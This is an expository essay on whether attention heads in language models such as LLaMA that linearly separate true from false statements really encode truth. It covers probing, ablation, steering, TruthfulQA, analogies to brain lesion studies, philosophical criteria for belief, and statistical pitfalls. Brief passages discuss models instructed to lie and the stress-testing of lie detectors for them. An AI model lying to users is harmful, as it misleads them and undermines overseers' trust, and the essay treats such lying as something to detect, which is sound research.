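# Do attention heads that separate true from false statements encode truth?

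## Attention heads, probes and the comparison with brain lesions

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network used in present-day language models. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and each one copies information from earlers words of a text to later ones. Researchers can give a model true and false statements and record a single head's output on each. For some heads, a very simple classifier can then tell the true statements from the false ones fairly well using only that output. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) called such heads "truthful" in *Inference-Time Intervention* and took their findings to suggest that language models may internally represent how likely something is to be true. Neurologists have made similar inferences, from a brain region to a mental function, for about two centuries and have learned a lot about how these inferences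 go wrong.

### What one head adds

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector, so the vector at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The residual stream does no processing of its own. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's residual stream into a probability for every possible next token.

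The attention step consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each token, a head computes a short vector from the residual stream of every token up to that point, takes a weighted average of these vectors, maps the average back to full size, and adds it to the residual stream. Each weight depends on both the current token and the token being weighted. In "The city of Paris is in France", a head at the word "France" might put most of its weight on "Paris" and bring over information about the city that earlier layers had stored there. A head whose output differs between true and false statements may therefore be carrying the result of a comparison that an earlier component made.

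In the notation of Li and colleagues, the attention step of layer $l$ is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \, \mathrm{Att}_l^h\!\left(P_l^h x_l\right)$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream entering the layer and $H$ is the number of heads. The matrix $P_l^h$ maps the stream down into the small space in which head $h$ works, $\mathrm{Att}_l^h$ mixes in information from the other tokens, and $Q_l^h$ maps the result back up. The equation leaves out the MLP and the rescaling of vectors between steps, as Wang and Veitch (2025) point out for their version in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* It shows that the heads' contributions are simply added together, so a researcher can remove one term from the sum and leave the other heads of that layer unchanged. The later layers then read an altered total, so the removal affects them too.

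Much of the work on truth and attention heads uses the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model or models derived from it. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists the model at 6.7 billion parameters, with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers of 32 heads. It has 1,024 heads in total, each with a working space of 128 numbers. The largest model in the family has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in total.

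### Reading activations and changing them

A model's activations are the internal vectors it computes on a given input. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a label such as true or false. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. A good probe gives a value near 1 for the activations that "The city of Paris is in France" produces, and a value near 0 if the sentence ends in "Canada". Li and colleagues trained one probe per head, on the 128 numbers the head computes before they are mapped back to the residual stream. The heads with the best probes are called candidate truth heads, whether or not they encode truth.

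The weights of a probe also define a direction in the space of activations, called the truth direction, that separates true statements from false ones. Another way to find such a direction is to average the activations for true statements and subtract the average for false statements. "The city of Paris is in France" should lie further along it than "The city of Paris is in Canada". The two methods can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* that training may tilt a probe's direction to avoid interference from another feature that varies in the data, while the difference of averages is not adjusted in this way. "Truth direction" is also only a label, since the direction may follow a property other than truth.

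Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one. With an AUROC of 0.9, a true sentence such as the France one would outrank a false sentence such as the Canada one in nine out of ten random pairs, on average. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe separates the items well but ranks the false ones higher.

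Probes only read activations, while three other techniques change them as the model runs. One of these, ablation, removes a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set the component's output to zero. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists three gentler ways: replacing the output with its average over many inputs, adding random noise to it, or substituting its value from another input. For example, one could zero a head's output while the model processes "The city of Paris is in France. This statement is:" and check whether "TRUE" becomes a less likely continuation.

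Steering adds a vector to the activations to shift the output. Subtracting a truth direction while the model reads the same Paris prompt might push its answer towards "FALSE". Inference-time intervention, the method in Li and colleagues' paper of the same name, steers a small set of candidate truth heads towards truth.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. A researcher could record a head's output on "The city of Paris is in France", insert it while the model reads "The city of Paris is in Canada", and see whether the verdict moves towards "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark ran a similar experiment on residual-stream activations. Their prompt gave two statements with the correct verdicts, then left a third, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", for the model to judge. They copied in activations one at a time from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago",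 and measured how far each one shifted the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE". The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes patching, which helps to trace the causal relations between components, from ablation, which measures how important a component is.

### What TruthfulQA counts as true

All of these methods need labelled statements, and for candidate truth heads the labels have often come from the benchmark *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, a leading model at the time, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so astrological lore is false however many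 people believe it. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful.

Li and colleagues split TruthfulQA's reference answers into 5,918 question–answer pairs, each labeled true or false. They stressed that the data do not cover the full range of meanings of "truth" and that they were studying one aspect, the avoidance of common human misconceptions. This restriction matters for any claim about a head, because a probe trained on TruthfulQA has learned to tell corrections from popular errors, and simple facts such as which country Paris is in are not the subject of popular errors. Marks and Tegmark instead compiled sets of simple, uncontroversial statements that a model is very likely to get right. One set follows the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", and others compare two numbers or translate a Spanish word.

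Wording alone can also help distinguish true answers from false ones. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer in a later two-answer version of TruthfulQA by six surface features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length in words, the average length of its tokens and how varied its vocabulary is. A classifier given only these features, without the question, reached an AUROC of 0.715. On HaluEval QA, another benchmark of correct and made-up answers, a classifier using the same features reached 0.973, largely because the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Negation and length are rival properties here, meaning properties other than truth that would produce the same separation.

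### Lesions, recordings and stimulation

Neuroscientists connect places in the brain with functions in three main ways, and each resembles one of the techniques above. Recording brain activity during a task resembles probing. Studying what a patient can no longer do after brain damage resembles ablation, a parallel that *Causal Abstraction* draws explicitly. Stimulating the brain with electric current resembles steering. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig made dogs' paws move by stimulating particular sites on the cortex, and the surgeon Wilder Penfield later used stimulation to map the human motor and sensory cortex. Verma and Kumar (2022), in *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, rank the evidence much as an interpretability researcher would. Brain imaging gives correlations and suggests where to look, but only lesions or stimulation can show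 that an area plays a causal part. Activation patching has no close counterpart among these methods, because nobody can transfer the state of one brain area into another brain.

Localizationism is the view that particular parts of the brain carry out particular mental functions. Its first influential advocate, the physician Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), remembered schoolmates with good verbal memories and bulging eyes and, as *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology* recounts, inferred an organ of verbal memory in the frontal lobes. He later read character from bumps on the skull. Pierre Flourens tested localizationism by cutting out parts of animals' brains, found no specific cognitive losses after small lesions, and concluded that cognitive functions have no separate locations in the cerebrum. Opinion shifted in 1861, when Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient named Leborgne, who could say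 only "tan", and found damage in the left frontal lobe. A second patient, Lelong, who could say only a handful of words, had similar damage. In 1874 Carl Wernicke placed a centre for comprehension in the temporal lobe and proposed that a bundle of fibres linked it to Broca's area. According to Tremblay and Brambati (2024), in *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language*, a reanalysis almost 150 years after Broca's work found that both of his patients had damage extending beyond the area he had singled out. Leborgne's case was also doubtful evidence because, according to *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, he had had epilepsy since youth and worsening neurological symptoms for 11 years. In the 1920s Karl Lashley argued again that the brain works as a whole, while localizationists came to rely on the double dissociation, in which two different lesions impair two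 tasks in opposite patterns.

Ablations are far cleaner experiments than strokes. Investigators can't control the size or place of a stroke's damage, and some regions suffer more often than others. An ablation removes exactly the chosen component and, in the words of *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), only "for that specific run", so the next run starts from an intact model. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists further advantages of artificial networks: recordings carry no noise, the same neurons are there unchanged the next day, and every laboratory can study the identical model. A researcher can ablate each of 1,024 heads in turn on the same thousand statements, then repeat the process with randomly chosen heads for comparison. An ablated model's weights don't change, whereas patients recover in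 part as their brains reorganize, so a neurologist who tests someone months after a stroke is examining a brain that has adapted to its injury.

Ablation also has some disadvantages compared with lesion studies. Damaged tissue often keeps part of its function, and *Built to Last* (2018), a simulation study of the moth's olfactory network, found that deleting neurons entirely was an unreliable substitute for partial injury when the injured population was small. When researchers all study the same LLaMA model, even a thousand ablations are observations of one individual, whereas lesion researchers compare many brains.

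The comparison with brain lesions is about method and does not require a head to resemble a brain area. In the most direct comparison so far, *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) disrupted layers of a 13-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text, then gave it a picture-naming test used with stroke patients. They used the model's errors to predict where a human brain would have been damaged. In 67% of the picture-naming conditions, the prediction matched the lesions of patients with similar errors better than chance. They warn that such a match does not imply that the two systems share a mechanism.

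Better access to a system also does not settle what its parts do. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, observes that researchers can record and manipulate everything in an artificial network and still struggle to explain it, so "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck". Her main example is selectivity. Neuroscientists long assumed that a cell that responds strongly and specifically to a stimulus must matter for processing it. When researchers at DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from artificial networks, the highly selective ones proved no more important than the rest. A candidate truth head is similarly selective for true statements over false ones. If a head separates the two sets, what further results would justify saying that it encodes truth?

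## Stating the claim: separation, information, use and representation

The answer depends on what "encodes truth" means, because the phrase covers several claims that call for different evidence. Suppose a probe on one of LLaMA's heads reaches an AUROC of 0.9 on TruthfulQA. Someone who says that this head encodes truth could mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. The head's output separates the true answers from the false ones in TruthfulQA.
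2. The output carries information about truth across many kinds of statement.
3. The model uses that information when it produces text.
4. The head represents truth, which means that it can also misrepresent it.
5. The head holds the model's belief about the statement.

Evidence against one of these claims generally tells against the stronger ones too, but evidence for a claim leaves the stronger ones open.

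### From one dataset to information about truth

The claim of separation fails if the probe does no better than chance on TruthfulQA questions left out of its training. A probe that does better has still only learned to predict labels, which can differ from the truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, cites a dataset of scientific facts that includes the debatable sentence that humans have five senses. If the labels follow common opinion, a probe that tracks that opinion can score higher than one that tracks truth.

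To define the claim about information, Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses a quantity called mutual information:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $Z$ is the label (true or false), $h$ is the head's output, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half the statements are true, each label has one bit of uncertainty, and a head whose output determined every label would carry one bit of information about truth. A successful probe sets a lower bound on this information. The amount depends on the statements used to calculate it. A head could carry almost a full bit about truth in TruthfulQA and none about whether sums are correct, so the claim is incomplete without a description of the statements used.

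If a probe fails on statements that the model can judge correctly, that is evidence against the claim that the probe detects truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found such a case in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026). They trained probes on the residual stream with sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on sentences of this form. But in layers 4 to 10, they ranked negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards, with false ones above true ones. This would be expected if the early layers register whether the city and country belong together, which matches the truth of a sentence only when it has no "not". In the middle layers, the probes worked on both forms.

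### Whether the model uses the information

Information that a probe can extract may play no part in what the model does. *Still No Lie Detector* illustrates this with a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. The forecaster makes accurate predictions just by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe those predictions and goes on buying stocks according to his own mistaken views. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sees this as a general problem for probing, because probes show that activity correlates with something in the input but not what the activity does later in the system.

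Harding proposes a test for use. A researcher changes the head's output so that it carries less information about truth, keeps whatever else it carries, and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. Write $h(s)$ for the head's output on statement $s$ and $a$ for the intervention. The intervention reduces the information about truth if

$$H\big(g(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g(h(s))\big)$$

for every successful probe $g$ that is a plausible stand-in for the way later layers read the head. In words, each of these probes becomes less certain. Probes for other properties, such as the length of the statement, should give nearly the same predictions as before.

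The model's output must also get worse "in an expected way". Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If an intervention removes information about singular and plural, the two words should become about equally likely. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might be worse for the task, but it would not show that the model had been using that information. For a candidate truth head, the expected change is that the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" move closer together.

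Setting a head to zero does not meet this standard, because it removes everything the head carries, including any information about topic or negation. If the model's verdicts then get worse, the loss of truth information is only one possible cause. If a selective intervention left the verdicts unchanged, that would be evidence against use, although Harding notes that back-up mechanisms in later layers can hide an effect.

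### Representation and the possibility of error

Representations can be false, unlike the kind of information that smoke carries about fire, which is always true in the usage that *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes. A rock warming in the sun and a thermometer both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of showing it, so only the thermometer can be wrong.

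Harding therefore adds a third criterion to information and use, that the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Her example is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that some component misrepresents the noun "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would shift that component's activation towards the pattern for a noun, leave its other information unchanged, and check whether the model now classifies the sentence as grammatical. To test a candidate truth head, a researcher would take a false statement that the model labels true and correct the head's output. If the label changes to "FALSE", the head was misrepresenting the statement. If such corrections never repair a mistake, the claim that the head represents truth loses much of its support. A head whose output is unrelated to truth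 can't misrepresent it, because it doesn't represent truth at all.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, doubts that error belongs among the criteria for representation. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right serves a driver who keeps to the highways as well as a perfect map would. Accuracy therefore does not by itself explain whether the driver succeeds or fails. Yetman asks instead whether the system can exploit the information, whether doing so makes its behaviour robust under small changes in conditions, and whether the state helps cause that behaviour.

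Yetman also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a single task. A map of Toronto helps with any trip across the city, and a representation of truth should likewise help to explain what a model does in many tasks. On Harding's definition, a head could represent truth for the task of answering "TRUE" or "FALSE" and for nothing else. Calling such a head "truthful" without naming the task would overstate a modest finding. Even if Yetman is right about the definition, a head's errors are worth studying because they are a clue to which property it follows.

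### Four standards for belief

A person can suppose for the sake of argument that Paris is in Canada without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that even in minds with beliefs, some representational states are not beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for counting a representation as a belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

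Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on statements where the model should have true beliefs. This is because beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, but doesn't assume the same about quantum computing. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

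Accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects truth, because the test statements must be ones that researchers can label without dispute. For such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by scientists. Earlier probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated sentences, their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Adding some negated sentences to the training data did not solve the problem. Researchers can always add more, but other properties that coincide with truth are harder to separate from it.

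Coherence requires that the representation respect logic and meaning. If the head's output marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. A method that works for two sentences should also work when "and" joins them. Without coherence, it would be unclear what the model believed. Coherence can also be tested without knowing which statements are true. For example, we can check that "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" receive opposite verdicts without knowing the number.

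Burns and colleagues built a probing method on this idea in 2022. For a sentence $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, their probe $p$ learns without truth labels by minimizing the average of

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. A probe can satisfy both by giving every sentence without a "not" a value near 1 and every sentence with one a value near 0. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this is roughly what happened. In the last layer the averages were 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and the probe was right about truth only 55% of the time. More data would not remove the underlying difficulty. For any property $P$,

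$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

so "true and commonly believed" passes this test of coherence just as truth does.

Uniformity requires that one way of reading the representation work across subjects, from cities to numbers to job candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this as a practical requirement. Researchers want to read a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves, so they need a method that carries over from questions they can answer. A model might instead track truth with different heads for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. The evidence so far is mixed. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions appear in early to middle layers for simple facts and much later for arithmetic.

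Use requires that the representation guide the model's output in the way a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who wants to save money and can buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If an intervention pushes the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model should recommend the $75 player "because it is cheaper". The false belief has to combine with a goal and lead to a bad choice, which is a stricter test than a changed verdict on the statement itself. The standard is hard to apply in general because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing, and true beliefs are as useful for deceiving someone as for informing them.

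Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of accuracy corresponds to Harding's criterion of information, and both accounts require use. Their criteria of coherence and uniformity have no counterpart in Harding's account, which covers linguistic properties such as part of speech. Herrmann and Levinstein consider her criterion of misrepresentation redundant for their purposes, because anything that represents truth could assign a statement the wrong truth value.

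### A head that scores a misconception as true

Suppose a probe trained on simple facts about cities gives a high score to "If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck". The head might represent truth and misclassify this sentence, or it might represent what people commonly say and classify the sentence correctly, since people do say this about mirrors. We cannot tell which from the training data, because simple facts about cities are both true and widely accepted.

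Neuroscientists face a similar choice when a cell that responds to faces also responds to objects that look like faces. *Use and usability* (2026) explains that the response to a face-like object is a misrepresentation only if we assume that faces are what matters to the animal. Harding states the corresponding assumption explicitly by specifying the task in advance. If the task is to judge whether statements are true, one corrects the head's output on the mirror sentence and checks for a change from "TRUE" to "FALSE".

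Such a change would still fit both readings. A model might use common opinion as a guide to truth, so weakening the head's signal for common opinion could also make "FALSE" more likely. The experiment can distinguish these readings only if the intervention changes the head's information about truth without changing its information about common opinion. Harding accepts that this may sometimes be impossible, in which case there may be no fact about which of two correlated properties the activations represent.

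Herrmann and Levinstein's standards don't settle the case either. Accuracy applies only to statements on which the model should have true beliefs, and a head that scores one popular error as true can still be accurate on other statements. Coherence doesn't help, since people who accept the mirror superstition also reject its negation. Uniformity is more useful if the subjects include some where truth and common opinion differ. One could compare popular errors that the model corrects when asked directly with popular errors that it repeats. If the head represents what the model takes to be true, mostly the repeated errors should score high, whereas both groups should score high if the head follows common opinion.

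### The statement, the answer and honesty

In the examples so far, truth has been a property of a statement that the model reads. Researchers also speak of truth when they mean that the model's own answer is correct, or that the model is honest, meaning that its answer agrees with what it takes to be true. These properties come apart when a model is misinformed or has an instruction to lie:

| Case | Is the statement true? | Is the answer correct? | Is the answer honest? |
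|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and answers "FALSE" | No | Yes | Yes |
| It reads the same statement with an instruction to lie and answers "TRUE" | No | No | No |
| It reads a true statement about a town on which it is misinformed and answers "FALSE" | Yes | No | Yes |
| It reads that true statement with an instruction to lie and answers "TRUE" | Yes | Yes | No |

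Studies of candidate truth heads often infer one property from another. Li and colleagues trained their probes on answers from TruthfulQA that the model read but did not write, then steered the same heads to improve the model's own answers. This assumes that the signal that separates true from false answers when the model reads them can also make the answers it writes more truthful.

A model that answers wrongly when it is unsure is not being dishonest. Probes sometimes classify statements more accurately than the model's own answers do, and some researchers concluded from this that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the disagreement could have other causes. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, it documented three kinds of disagreement and found that probes are often better calibrated where the model's output is uncertain.

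A test of honesty needs an independent standard for what the model takes to be true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use the model's default belief, which is the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They identified this belief by sampling five answers to each question. By their definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it calls the Earth flat, even though the claim suits the role. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user sees the same falsehood whatever led the model to produce it. Someone interested in deception might prefer to call the flat-earther's answer acting.

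Training a model to role-play can also change what it says much more than it changes a probe's score. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to speak as historical figures. They tested it on claims those figures would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the training raised the probe scores of these claims by only 0.05. They use "belief" as shorthand for a mixture of probe scores and behaviour, and acknowledge that the probes may track a related property such as coherence.

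### Belief without an inner representation

Many philosophers would object that belief does not require an inner representation. Robert Stalnaker, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. According to interpretationism, a related view that Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) discuss in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system has whatever beliefs and desires make sense of its actions. Decision theorists also derive an agent's beliefs from its preferences without looking inside it. On any of these views, a model could believe that Paris is in France even if no head, layer or direction represented the truth of that sentence.

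Herrmann and Levinstein concede the point about belief in general but reply that language models are an unusual case. Researchers have plenty of behavioural evidence about people but poor access to their brains. With a language model, they can inspect all the activations, but the behaviour is harder to interpret. For example, offering a model a bet does not reveal its beliefs, because it can't collect the winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore consider looking inside the model more promising than studying its behaviour.

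This is a good reason to look for inner representations, but it does not show that belief consists in having them. The reply is also weaker than it was in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein could write that language models do not engage in long-term planning. Models that work as agents on long tasks give us much more behaviour to interpret. Finding a head that tracks truth would therefore not be enough to prove that a model has beliefs, nor would failing to find one prove that it has none.

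### A form of words for a testable claim

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by claiming only what their experiments can test. For example, *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that a model's residual stream carries information about a statement's coherence before the model gives its verdict. The paper treats calling this information a concept as a further claim that needs more evidence, including evidence that it generalizes to new kinds of rules and plays a causal part in the model's judgment.

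A claim about heads should name the heads and how the researchers chose them, the property, the statements, the rival properties and the expected effect on behaviour. For example:

> In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the ten attention heads whose probes perform best on city statements carry information about whether statements about cities and numbers are literally true. Negation, length and popularity do not account for this information. Reducing it, while preserving as much of the heads' other information as possible, weakens the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" more than an equally strong change to ten random heads from the same layers does.

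Each sentence could be false. The probes might fail on numbers, a probe for popularity might explain the scores, or the randomly drawn heads might matter just as much. To claim representation in Harding's sense, the researchers would also have to show that correcting the heads' outputs fixes some of the model's mistakes. To claim belief, they would also need evidence of coherence, of uniformity across subjects beyond cities and numbers, and of effects on choices such as which record player to buy.

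## Measuring whether a head separates true from false statements

Any claim that attention heads encode truth starts with a set of heads chosen by probing. The usual method for choosing them comes from Li and colleagues, who wanted to find a small number of places in LLaMA where they could steer the model towards truthful answers.

### One probe for each head

Li and colleagues joined each of the 5,918 TruthfulQA answers to its question and ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the text. They recorded the vector of 128 numbers that each of the model's 1,024 heads computed at the last token, the only token at which a head has access to the whole answer. They randomly assigned four-fifths of the question–answer pairs to a training set and the other 1,184 or so to a validation set.

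For each head they then fitted a logistic probe to the training set:

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\langle \theta, x \rangle}}$$

Here $x$ is the head's 128 numbers, $\theta$ is the probe's 128 weights, and $\langle \theta, x \rangle$ is the weighted sum. If the sum is positive, the probability is above 0.5 and the probe labels the answer true. A head's score is the share of validation pairs that its probe labels correctly. Li and colleagues ranked all the heads by this score and used the top 48 in most of their steering experiments.

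The best head, the 18th in the 14th layer, scored 83.3%. Many heads in every layer did no better than chance, and the information appeared mostly in the early to middle layers. A single linear probe on the outputs of all 1,024 heads together reached 84.4%, only 1.1 percentage points more than the probe on the best head.

A probe can score above 50%, the baseline Li and colleagues give for random guessing, without learning anything about truth. TruthfulQA has on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a probe that always answered "false" would be right about 56% of the time. The best head scores 27 points higher than that.

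An accuracy of 83.3% also means that the probe mislabeled one pair in six. When Li and colleagues plotted the best head's outputs, the true and false answers overlapped heavily. For the plot's second axis, they trained another probe whose weights had to be at right angles to those of the first. It also did better than chance, and they concluded that truth occupies a subspace with several dimensions rather than a single direction.

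That conclusion does not follow from the result. A probe may give weight to numbers that carry no information about truth because they help cancel noise. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) explain this for brain recordings in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*. For example, a head might have only two numbers, one that rises with truth but also contains noise, and one that contains only noise from the same source. A good probe might use the weights 1 and −0.5. The direction at right angles to it has the weights 0.5 and 1, which still include half of the informative number, so it would separate true from false answers to some extent even though truth affects only one number. The head might also carry two rival properties, such as negation and length, along different directions.

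### How well the luckiest head would score

Among 1,024 heads, some will score well by luck. Suppose that no head carried any information about truth and every probe was merely guessing. On $n$ validation pairs, half of them true, the accuracy of one probe would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The highest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best head would score roughly

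$$0.5 + 3.25 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Independent validation items | Standard deviation of one probe's accuracy | Best of 1,024 uninformative heads |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 points | about 75% |
| 163 | 3.9 points | about 63% |
| 1,184 | 1.5 points | about 55% |

These figures assume that the heads' scores are independent, which is not quite right. The heads use overlapping information and are tested on the same validation pairs, so their errors are probably correlated. If so, there are effectively fewer than 1,024 independent scores, and the highest score produced by chance would usually be a little lower than the table gives.

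An accuracy of 83.3% on 1,184 pairs is about 23 standard deviations above 50%, so luck cannot explain it. A probe that always answers "false" gets 56%, and with that as the baseline instead of 50%, the highest score expected from luck is still only about 61%.

The ranking of the heads is less reliable, especially in small samples. Suppose two heads have probes with long-run accuracies of 75% and 70%. The worse head would score higher about 0.3% of the time on 1,184 pairs, and about a quarter of the time on 40 pairs. Li and colleagues write that their method can find its heads and directions with as few as 40 samples. That may be enough for steering, which spreads its effect over dozens of heads, but it is too few to show that one head tracks truth better than heads with similar scores.

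The best score, 83.3%, is also slightly too high, because Li and colleagues chose the best head using the same validation set they scored it on. If ten heads all had a long-run accuracy of 82%, the best of them would score about 83.7% on a validation set of 1,184 pairs. The overestimate is only a percentage point or two at this sample size.

### Keeping the answers to one question together

A probe can also do well because the validation set resembles the training set too closely. Li and colleagues describe a split that assigns question-answer pairs at random, so answers to the same question end up in both sets. A question has about seven answers, and the chance that the other six are all in the validation set with any given validation answer is $0.2^6$, or about 1 in 16,000. The training set might contain "You will have seven years of bad luck", labeled false, while the validation set contains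 "You get seven years of bad luck". A probe could label the second answer correctly because the head's output is nearly the same for both, even if the probe had learned nothing that applies to other questions.

A grouped split fixes this by putting all the answers to a question on the same side. Li and colleagues did hold out whole questions when they evaluated steering.

Brain decoding has the same requirement. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a decoder that learns to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog. It would succeed on new recordings of responses to the same two pictures even if they came from the retina, where any two different pictures produce different responses. Adding more pictures would not help if the same ones appeared in training and testing. To show that a brain area separates cats from dogs, researchers must test the decoder on cats and dogs that were not in the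 training pictures.

The grouping of answers by question also affects how high an uninformative head can score by chance. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the error of treating related observations as independent. He found it in 12% of the papers in a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. A validation set with a fifth of TruthfulQA's 817 questions has 163 questions. If a head got either all of a question's answers right or all of them wrong, the set would contain only 163 independent items, however many answers it had. The best of 1,024 uninformative heads would then score about 63% by chance, still far below 83.3%.

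The right unit for grouping depends on the data and the claim. For *RealControlBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded language models carrying out tasks on a computer. They labeled each step safe or unsafe and kept all the steps of a task on the same side of the split. For statements about cities, researchers could group by city. If they want to claim that a head handles negation, they should also hold out every sentence with a "not", since Poulis and colleagues found probes that were almost perfect on plain sentences but wrong on almost all negated ones.

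### Control tasks with random labels

A probe with enough weights can fit any labels. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009) compares separating 100 data points in a 100-dimensional space to separating two points on a sheet of paper with a line, which is always possible. Similarly, a probe on a head's 128 numbers can almost always separate 128 training statements perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on a small training set is therefore not evidence that the head separates true from false statements.

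Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe owes to this kind of flexibility. In their main example, a probe has to predict each word's part of speech. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it throughout, so "dog" might always have the label 7. These labels mean nothing, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing words. The probe's selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

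$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than similarly accurate probes with hidden layers. They also found that probes on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, were about as accurate as probes on a random representation but much more selective.

To adapt the method to truth heads, the random labels must be attached to something that recurs. If each statement had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new statements, and the control accuracy would be 50% however much the probe had memorized. For TruthfulQA, one could group near-identical answers, toss a coin to label each group, and then split the pairs at random as before. If the probe predicted these labels for 65% of the validation answers, recognizing familiar answers could account for a good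 part of its 83.3% accuracy on the true and false labels. If it predicted only 50% correctly, recognizing familiar answers would not explain that accuracy.

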